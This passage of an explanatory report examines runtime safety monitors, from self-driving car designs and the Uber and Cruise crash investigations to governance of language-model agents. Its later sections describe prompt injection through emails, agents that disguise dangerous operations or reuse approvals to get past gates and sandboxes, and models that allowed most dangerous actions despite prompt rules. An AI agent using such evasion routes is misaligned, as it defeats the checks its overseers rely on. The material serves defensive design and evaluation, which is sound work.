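Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, work out when a monitor may relax this rule. Their design extends an earlier one, Perception Simplex, which protects a self-driving car when its learned obstacle detector misses something. Perception Simplex has a second detector that applies simple geometry to LiDAR data. It always finds a stationary obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

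y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, for example, the detector would find anything at least half a metre tall from 20 m away. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within 20 m, which at a braking rate of 4 m/s² means at most 12.6 m/s, ignoring delay. If the learned system overlooks an obstacle that matters, the safety layer stops the car.

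Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the learned system and the safety layer. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first returns the constraint that the action violates, such as the obstacle's position, and requests a new plan. It checks that plan too, and brakes if the plan fails. This can't weaken the guarantee, because every action that reaches the wheels either has passed the check or comes from the safety layer itself.

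Information in the other direction is riskier. Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. They then sort the learned functions by their relation to the learned obstacle detector:

- An independent function has no path to or from the detector. Their example is lane detection.
- An upstream function feeds the detector, as image preprocessing might.
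- A downstream function uses the detector's output, as a planner does.

The safety layer may use independent functions but not upstream ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each arrow. The probability that it reaches the car's final command is then:

| Function the safety layer uses | What has failed | Perception Simplex | With the new link |
|---|---|---|---|
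| Lane detection (independent) | Obstacle detector only | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection (independent) | Both | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Preprocessing (upstream) | Obstacle detector only | 0 | 0 |
| Preprocessing (upstream) | Both | 0 | 0.25 |

Perception Simplex never protected the car against bad lane detection, which can steer it into oncoming traffic whether or not an obstacle is present. Using lane detection therefore leaves the original guarantee intact, although the risk outside that guarantee rises from 0.5 to 0.625, compared with 0.75 if there were no safety layer. The safety layer had its own path from the LiDAR, so bad preprocessing could not affect it. If it also used the preprocessed data, one fault could make both detectors miss an obstacle. The guarantee would then be lost, because the risk it covers would rise from zero to 0.25.

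Bansal and colleagues exclude downstream functions because a link from them would create a loop, which their analysis of a single cycle can't handle. This is the problem of circular assumptions again, and solving it would require reasoning about the system's behavior over time.

The proof is sound, but it counts two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even when both use the same camera. In the car that Bansal and colleagues tested, one neural network trained end to end produces both the obstacle detections and the lane estimates, so low sun or a flaw in that network could corrupt both at once. Suppose the learned detector misses a van ahead, and the lane estimate wrongly puts the van in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues say that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes,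 because such cases were already outside the guarantee. The guarantee does still hold, but their own comparison of risks shows that faulty lane detection adds a way for the car to fail. Before relying on the design, an engineer should measure how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together.

The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. It still holds for obstacles moving away from the car, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

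Bansal and colleagues tested the link from lane detection in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design in each test. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | No collisions, finished 10 of 10 |
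| Perception Simplex | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 7 of 10 |

In the next-lane test, the share of routes completed rose from 10% to 70%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of collisions in that test isn't evidence of safety, because even the unprotected car avoided the obstacle. In the same-lane test, both safety designs prevented a collision that happened in every run without them, but ten similar runs can't establish a low collision rate, so the guarantee has to come from the proof.

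Bansal and colleagues tested the request for a new plan in a different simulator, because the driving network in the main tests couldn't accept constraints. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) with an undetected obstacle in its lane, a situation in which the designs in the main tests had always stopped permanently. They report only route completion for this test, and they haven't yet run both links in one car.

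### Hazards that the specification leaves out

All these methods compare a system with a specification, which defines what counts as safe. If the specification omits a hazard, every component built from it will miss that hazard.

Suppose the inspection robot approaches an open hatch in the floor. The specification requires the robot to stop before it hits an obstacle, but doesn't count a hole as an obstacle. The LiDAR scans horizontally, so it reports 3 m of free distance. The monitor passes the command, the ethical reviewer finds no rule against it, and the robot drives into the hatch even though no theorem has failed. Three monitors built by three separate teams would all have passed the command too, and even the strongest partition would only have kept them from interfering with one another.

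Even Knight and Leveson's experiment couldn't detect an omission from the specification. The reference program followed the same specification as the students' programs, so if the specification had left out a type of missile, a program that ignored that type would have counted as correct.

Separate specifications can help if different people write them. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before programming began. In another experiment, one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language, which Knight and Leveson call independence in syntax only. A technician who works in the robot's building is more likely to think of the hatch than a second programmer with the same list of requirements.

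### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to extend such guarantees to advanced AI is a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It argues that current safety practice relies mainly on testing, which isn't enough for critical uses. It proposes three components instead:

- a world model, which predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output;
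- a safety specification, which states in the terms of that model what must not happen;
- a verifier, which gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification.

The inspection robot has a small version of this. Its world model is the braking formula, its specification is that the robot must not hit anything, and its verifier is the proof about the recoverable set. The proposal would do the same for systems whose actions affect chemistry, economies or people's beliefs, although nobody has a formula for those effects.

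Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model. At level 2, a machine-learned model generates a range of causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that experts wrote by hand. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. That would be the strongest guarantee, but few useful properties hold in every possible world. The robot's braking proof, for example, fails in a world with ice on the floor.

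The main doubt about the proposal is whether anyone can build a good enough world model. A guarantee can be no more certain than the model behind it. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most 1 in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The chance of harm in the real world could then be as high as

0.000001 + 0.01,

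or about 1 in 100. Model error acts here as the common cause did for redundant checks, and a better proof doesn't reduce it. AI already helps to prove theorems about operating systems, which will make the verifier cheaper, but it doesn't show that the theorems describe the world.

Surveys of learned world models support this doubt. *World Models* (2024) judged that the most recent models had too many safety problems for critical uses such as robotics. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through the model's memory, the way a planner scores its predictions, or the feedback that updates it. A planner adds to the danger because it searches for actions that the model rates highly, including some whose dangers the model has underestimated.

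One of the two main responses comes from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which argues for models that agents learn from experience but that engineers can also analyse formally. It cites methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the original. A proof could then include some of the previously unknown model error as a number, but only for situations like those in which the agent collected its data.

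The other response is to let a learned model make suggestions but base the decision on established physics. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies this to predicting collisions between objects in orbit. Its learned world model is subordinate to a validated calculation of the orbits, and this combination scored highest of the five methods compared, ahead of language models trained for the task. Orbits suit the approach because people have had accurate equations for them for centuries. The company behind GURU also plans to use it for small nuclear reactors, where several parts of the design are still research targets. An agent that negotiates contracts or advises patients would need an equally trustworthy model of how people respond, and no such model exists.

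## What happens when the components disagree, or when stopping is dangerous?

Even when each component behaves as proved, their commands can conflict. Designers therefore need a rule for which command takes priority. Many systems stop when the right action is uncertain, but a stopped machine can also cause harm.

### Three orders for one robot

Suppose a fire alarm goes off while the inspection robot is in an aisle that doubles as an evacuation route. Smoke cuts its LiDAR's reliable detection range from 1.8 m to 0.9 m. The navigator still proposes 1.5 m/s, but the robot needs 1.725 m to stop from that speed, so the monitor orders a stop. Stopping in the aisle would break the ethical reviewer's rule against blocking evacuation routes, and the nearest side bay is 12 m ahead.

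The energy budget has 1,000 J left. Driving uses 50 J per metre, and the computers and sensors use 20 J per second whether or not the robot moves. Reaching the bay at speed v therefore costs

50 × 12 + 20 × 12/v = 600 + 240/v joules.

Moving slowly, at 0.5 m/s, the robot would use 1,080 J, which is more than its energy budget allows. If it stands still, it uses up the budget in 50 s and is then stuck in the aisle.

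### Five ways to settle it

The simplest rule is to rank the components in a fixed order. Simplex puts the monitor first, and this rule is fast and easy to analyse, but it can lead to rapid switching. If drifting smoke makes the LiDAR's range alternate between 0.9 m and 1.8 m, the robot will brake and accelerate repeatedly. The pendulum system described earlier avoids this by using a stricter threshold for giving back control than for taking it. A fixed order also means that no other component can correct a mistake by the top one. If the designers put the ethical reviewer first, the robot would drive through the smoke at 1.5 m/s and would hit a drum that it first detected 0.9 m away at a speed of about 1.3 m/s.

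Giving every component a veto can leave the robot with no permitted action. The monitor rejects 1.5 m/s, the budget rules out 0.5 m/s and the ethical reviewer rejects standing still. A robot that receives no command stands still anyway, so the ethical reviewer's veto has no effect.

Voting can end in deadlock. The monitor votes to stop, the ethical reviewer votes to drive on and the budget component votes to save power, so no option has a majority. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, gives a similar example in which three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight. Voting also gives each component equal weight, although only the monitor has evidence about stopping distances.

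A separate arbiter can do better if the components send it limits instead of verdicts. The monitor's limit is the speed at which the robot stops within 0.9 m:

0.4v + v²/2 ≤ 0.9, or v ≤ 1.0 m/s.

The budget requires 600 + 240/v ≤ 1,000, so v must be at least 0.6 m/s. Any speed between 0.6 and 1.0 m/s takes the robot to the bay within both limits, so the three orders were compatible. But the arbiter is a single point of failure, because no command reaches the motors if it crashes. It should be small enough to verify, and the monitor should check its decision so that a mistake can delay the robot but not cause a collision.

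Finally, the robot can ask an operator, who may know that nobody is using the aisle. The trip uses 840 J at 1 m/s, which leaves 160 J, enough to wait 8 s. If the operator takes longer, the robot can no longer reach the bay at that speed. The designers must therefore decide what the robot does while it waits. Here it could start towards the bay at once and let the operator stop it.

### Safety without progress

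In computer science, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot hitting a drum. A progress or "liveness" property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot leaving the aisle.

Vetoes can secure only safety. Let Aᵢ be the set of actions that component i permits in the current state. A system of vetoes permits only the actions in every set:

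A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Every action in this intersection meets every component's condition. Adding a component can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, so it can't make the system less safe by the existing conditions. But it can rule out every action except standing still, in which case the robot avoids driving into a drum only because it never moves.

Proving that the robot makes progress also requires that, in every state, at least one permitted action brings it closer to its goal by some minimum amount, and that the arbiter chooses such an action. At 1 m/s, the inspection robot gets 10 cm closer to the bay in each 100 ms cycle and arrives after 120 cycles. Unlike the proof that the robot avoids collisions, this proof assumes that nothing blocks the aisle.

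Adding a deadline makes progress easier to monitor. Without one, no observation can show that the robot has broken the progress property, because it might still leave the aisle later. If the property is "the robot leaves within 20 s", a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the deadline passes. It can also predict one, since a robot 12 m from the bay with 10 s left can't arrive in time at 1 m/s.

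Tsai and Hariri (2026) apply this idea to a simulated car in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. A command that causes no collision may still make the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and accepts it only if every predicted state is safe and still allows the car to finish its mission. Otherwise, a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

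Tsai and Hariri planted faults in the high-level commands and ran each design 108 times. The car completed 44% of its missions both with no runtime assurance and with a Simplex design that checked only driving safety. It completed 73% with the mission-level monitor. The completion rate rose from 52% when a monitor predicted one step ahead to 72% when it predicted four.

In all 30 runs that failed with the mission-level monitor, the fallback had already taken over, and 24 of those runs included a driving safety failure. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the fallback's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic. That is plausible, since slowing down in lane doesn't take a car back to a checkpoint. But in nine of the failures, the monitor also detected the mission fault late or not at all.

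### Tempe, 2018: an emergency brake switched off

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system and one human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

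| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; system plans to steer around it |
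| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; system sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement and often treated her as stationary.

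Uber built in the suppression deliberately, saying it was worried about false alarms causing extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without trying to make the impact less severe. Unlike the delay in the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, Uber's delay could continue past the last moment when the system could still prevent a collision.

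The NTSB's speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the one-second suppression began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph instead of 39 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s³, and under that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. Removing the suppression would have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed the limit.

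The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have provided a second layer of protection, but the companies had set it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that both systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. They also said that the brake module had no way to decide which command to prioritize if both systems tried to brake.

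Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, for 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the SUV was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was designed to work. Even a partial reduction in speed would have made the impact less severe.

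The human operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before impact and looked up again about 1 s before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticized Uber for removing a second operator from its test vehicles and for rarely checking what the remaining one did. The system made her task harder by giving no alert when suppression began. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also enabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving.

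### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

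Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision, but after a side impact it could move the car out of traffic instead. It estimated where the car had been hit from the positions of objects tracked just before impact. The car's LiDARs had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car.

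The car stopped 1.78 s after impact and began to move again 0.05 s later. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the edge of that lane was marked incorrectly on its map. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which its fault monitoring treated as a loss of driving ability. It never recognized that a woman was underneath it. Had it not stopped, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out. A simple check on the wheels limited the harm after the much more complex object tracking had failed.

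The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticizes this term. It means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, and another action may carry less risk. Koopman argues that after hitting something that might be a person, a car should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within 5 s of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

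Waiting has a cost, since another vehicle might hit a car that is standing in traffic. Suppose dragging a person is 100 times as harmful as blocking the lane, and p is the probability that someone is under the car. Pulling over then does less expected harm only if

100p < 1 − p,

which means p must be below about 1%. A car that has just hit a person and lost track of her can't justify so low an estimate. Staying put is also easier to reverse, because remote staff can still tell the car to pull over a few seconds later.

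NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make them pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Koopman conjectures that earlier criticism of driverless taxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

The accounts differ more on the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 s before impact, when she landed in its lane, but it sent the braking command 0.25 s before impact. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, whereas Koopman emphasizes that the car had been tracking both the pedestrian and the other vehicle and could have slowed down earlier. The accounts agree on the second movement. Although Cruise paid for its analysis, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

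### How production cars choose between two plans

Many newer driving systems combine a large learned model with a second system that checks it or can replace it. Mobileye, NVIDIA and Waymo have each publicly described how their systems do this, in varying detail.

The clearest rule comes from a Mobileye investor presentation that appears to date from 2024 or earlier. It describes a design with three parts. The Primary proposes an answer, such as where the lane is, and the Guardian judges whether that answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the answer from the third part, the Fallback. This always produces a decision, so it can't end in a three-way tie.

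Mobileye states that if each part fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². If each part fails with probability exactly ε, the combination can fail in three ways:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its answer: ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer, and the Fallback is wrong too: (1 − ε)ε².
- The Primary is right, the Guardian wrongly rejects its answer, and the Fallback is wrong: (1 − ε)ε².

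The total failure rate is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three systems on a yes-or-no question. If ε is 0.01, the combination fails about once in 3,400 decisions.

As with other redundant checks, this result depends heavily on the components failing independently. To make that more likely, Mobileye builds one driving subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and LiDAR. It compares them to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Using different sensors should remove some shared causes of failure, but the comparison doesn't measure how often both subsystems fail together.

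Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer on board the car that verifies the trajectories the learned driving model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it "independent" and a "hard backstop".

Neither description specifies what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, which was the most important question in San Francisco. The checker is based on AI, so it isn't the small, verified monitor of a Simplex design. According to the 2025 article, the same part of Waymo's underlying model generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the onboard checker relies on those signals, one mistake could affect both the plan and the check.

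Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. This figure covers the whole service, so it doesn't show how much the checker contributes.

NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems side by side, as shown in a diagram for its Halos safety system (NVIDIA, 2025). One is a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. The other uses a single learned model called Alpamayo. The car's controls receive either a validated plan from the learned model or a fallback plan.

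The diagram doesn't show the rule for choosing between the plans, and second-hand accounts of the rule differ. Stellar Moments' summary of a January 2026 keynote by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, describes an evaluator that gives control to the conventional system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned model's.

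A rule based on confidence may leave the learned model in control when it is confidently wrong. A rule that compares paths must weigh comfort against safety, and a poor weighting could favour a smooth but riskier path. If both systems run on a single chip, as RoboHorizon says, a fault in that chip could disable the plan and its fallback together.

In June 2026, NVIDIA described rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that can work alongside learned models. It also described a software layer that isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo but doesn't explain what they check or how.

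The 2025 Halos brief reports that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, certified NVIDIA's operating system and development process to the strictest level of the car safety standard ISO 26262. It also reports that TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. These outside assessments support the claim that engineers built the system carefully, but the brief does not report how often the car chooses the wrong plan.

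## How are language-model agents split into proposing, approving and acting parts?

A language-model agent usually works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and some data, then writes a request to use a tool such as a file editor or an email account, and other software carries out the request. Designers can put a check between the request and the action, as Simplex does between a navigator and the motors. Telling the model in its prompt which actions need approval is easier, but it doesn't prevent the model from taking those actions without approval.

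### Instructions in a prompt

The model processes its prompt together with all its other input, including web pages and emails from strangers. It may misinterpret an instruction, or hostile text in an email may cause it to fail to follow one, an attack called prompt injection. In both cases, the software carries out the request the model generates. A partition, by contrast, blocks a forbidden write regardless of why the program attempted it.

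Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave three models from different families a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed operations five times, and together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous ones. Jing's main results count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone may grant its own request. This makes the figure less damning, because a model that asked a person every time, as the prompt required, would be counted as permitting every dangerous operation.

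The models' inconsistency is a problem even without that assumption. Even on the setting that minimizes randomness, a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same request.

Where the check runs also matters. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that even the most capable governance tools share a process with the agents they govern. Their example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which offers "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Although the checker's code is separate, an agent that can run code in the shared process might alter it. Zou and colleagues have a reason to stress this gap, since they propose their own operating system to fill it, but the toolkit's description supports them.

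### Four roles

Accountants have long required that nobody both propose and approve a sensitive operation, a principle called separation of duties. Jing's system applies it to an agent by dividing the work among four components:

1. The planner, a language model, proposes an action.
2. The gate, a rule-based program, allows the action, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate denies it.
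3. The executor, which has permissions that the planner lacks, verifies the approval and carries out the action.
4. The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

In runtime assurance terms, the planner is the mission controller and the gate is the monitor. There is no safety controller because the fallback is to refuse the action. Refusing to delete a file, for example, leaves the computer unchanged.

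The gate can check a proposal more easily if the planner submits a typed action, a form with fixed fields, rather than a line of command text. Many different commands can perform the same deletion, and a gate that searches the text has to recognize them all. In a typed action, the operation comes from a short list and the file's full location has its own field, so the gate only has to compare the fields with its rules.

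An approval must also cover exactly what will run. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a script that archives old logs, then edit the script before the executor runs it. Jing's executor therefore compares a fingerprint of the file's contents with the one the gate recorded, and it accepts each approval only once. Jing added these rules after tests showed that the first version checked only the description of the action and that a later version let an agent reuse an old approval.

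The gate may need rules from several parties. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. That permission doesn't settle whether a particular refund needs a manager's consent. Their design, AgentBound, checks each typed action against three sources of authority and applies the strictest verdict: the permissions someone delegated to the agent, the owner's signed rules, and a contract in which the website or service states what the action does and whether it is reversible. A signed receipt identifies the exact version of every rule, so an outsider can later repeat the decision.

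The auditor can review only what the log contains. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, it lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. Making the processes take turns reduced the loss to zero, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

### CaMeL: a planner that never reads untrusted text

AgentBound doesn't try to defend against prompt injection. CaMeL does, by splitting the planner itself. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a concrete version of Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the system works as follows:

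1. The privileged model sees the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to use and how data moves between them.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
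4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

For example, a user might ask the agent to send a quarterly report to the address in an accountant's latest email. The program has three steps: fetch the email, extract the address and send the report. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The interpreter treats whatever the model returns as an address, so the hidden instruction doesn't add a step to the program.

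The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The three steps would then send the report to the attacker, which is why CaMeL needs labels. One label records that the address came from the email, and another lists who may read the report. A policy compares the recipient with that list and denies the call.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, gives a similar example. An injected prompt can't change the subject or body of a message, and the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label after extraction. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything, so everything it writes counts as untrusted and the same policy would deny every email.

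If the interpreter is correct, untrusted text can't add a step to the program, and no value can reach a tool call that the policies forbid. This is a real guarantee, but it leaves several things open:

- A value may be false. If a forged invoice gives the wrong amount, the quarantined model may extract it faithfully.
- The program may contain a choice that depends on untrusted text. If it pays a supplier once an email confirms delivery, whoever writes the email decides whether it pays.
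- Someone has to write the policies, and a missing policy protects nothing.
- The privileged model may misunderstand the request, and CaMeL trusts the user even if the user is malicious.

The defence also reduces performance. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. Some loss is unavoidable, because a request such as "do the jobs listed in this email" requires a plan based on untrusted text. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences that filter text or change the prompt.

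CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT adds temporal-logic rules about the order of steps and checks the plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers systems of several agents, in which an injection hidden in one agent's database can spread to another agent. If the receiving agent treats a message as an instruction, it may also let in an injection, but the sender can't direct its work if it treats the message as untrusted data. CaMeL avoids this problem by having a single user.

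### How much each part contributes

An agent can do damage even when everything it reads is trustworthy, for instance by deleting a protected file to free up space. Jing tested whether the four roles prevent this, on the assumption that the agent itself is the attacker. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran eight variants of the system, five of which appear below. The middle column covers the 117 disguised operations that could actually run:

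| Variant | Disguised operations that got through | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that searches command text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles and a check of file contents | 36 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The last two variants differ only in the sandbox, a partition that limits where a program may write. It stopped 27 of the 36 operations that the roles had let through. The fall from 98.3% to 7.7% is therefore partly due to the operating system and not just the separation of roles, as Jing also points out. Checking file contents made no difference to disguised operations, but it raised the share of blocked approval attacks from 61.3% to 90.3%.

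The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised operations against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close largely by coincidence, because the simulation had predicted 3.0% for those 66, and none of the five operations it predicted would succeed was among the five that did. One of those that took effect exposed a gap in how the sandbox limits deletions.

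The full system handled openly dangerous operations worse than disguised ones. Its "false allow" rate on the openly dangerous ones was 23.0%, which corresponds to 17 of 74. Jing counts requests for approval as permissions, so some of the 17 may have been requests that a person might have refused.

The six wrongly denied tasks failed because the gate approved work in a temporary folder that the sandbox had closed off. Aligning the two components' lists of allowed folders should prevent most of these wrong denials. With only 54 ordinary tasks, the true rate of wrong denials could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

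Jing built both the system and the benchmark, decided the correct verdict for each case, and ran everything on one Windows computer. Another team's attacks might succeed more often. The comparison with and without the sandbox is more reliable than either percentage alone, because Jing tested both variants on the same cases. Jing also tested 88 of the disguised operations with the real sandbox on and off. The system refused 45 of them (51.1%) with the sandbox on but allowed them with it off, and none changed in the other direction.

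The tests also found four defects that design review had missed. In one, a programming error made the gate deny all requests of two types, which looked like strict enforcement.

### One decision across five planes

A gate that checks each request separately can miss harm that arises from a sequence of requests. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to email a customer, but emailing the document's contents to the customer is a leak. Tallam's reference architecture, a general design for companies to adapt, addresses this with a gate that keeps a record of the session.

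Tallam divides the system into five "planes". The reasoning plane, which is a policy engine rather than a language model, makes each decision. It takes into account the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the people or agents who delegated authority to it. The network, identity, data and endpoint planes (the endpoint is the machine or environment where the agent runs) enforce the decision using tools that companies already have, such as firewalls and login systems. After the agent reads the confidential document, the reasoning plane can withdraw the agent's permission to send external email, and the identity plane then issues credentials without that permission.

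The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, carries out the action, receives the result and records it. It can allow, block, modify, defer or roll back an action. It can also pause the agent, narrow the agent's permissions or ask a person.

When authority passes along a chain from a person through several agents, the last agent may use only

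K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ,

where Kᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions at step i. Suppose a manager can read finance files, send external email and approve payments. The manager passes the first two permissions to one agent, which passes only the first to another. The second agent can then read finance files and do nothing else. If every step obeys the rule that an agent can pass on only what it has, K* is simply the last set, so the intersection serves as a second check in case a step broke the rule. L3M's developers proved a similar rule for grants between agents.

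Tallam states four invariants:

- **Composed authority:** every action has the reasoning plane's approval, and each relevant plane has put its part of the decision into effect.
- **Mediation coverage:** the reasoning plane is present at every observable point in the agent's work.
- **Bounded composite authority:** no action uses a permission outside K*.
- **Evidence sufficiency:** every decision leaves a record of who acted, under whose authority, on what, under which rules and with what result.

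Tallam argues for these invariants but doesn't prove them, and the first two are open to doubt. Because some planes are slow, the design lets certain actions go ahead before every plane has finished, and rolls them back if one fails. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so composed authority can fail for them unless every plane must finish first. Mediation coverage is closer to a requirement than a result, since it depends on the agent's software exposing all seven points. Tallam acknowledges that most current agents offer little access to the moment when a plan forms.

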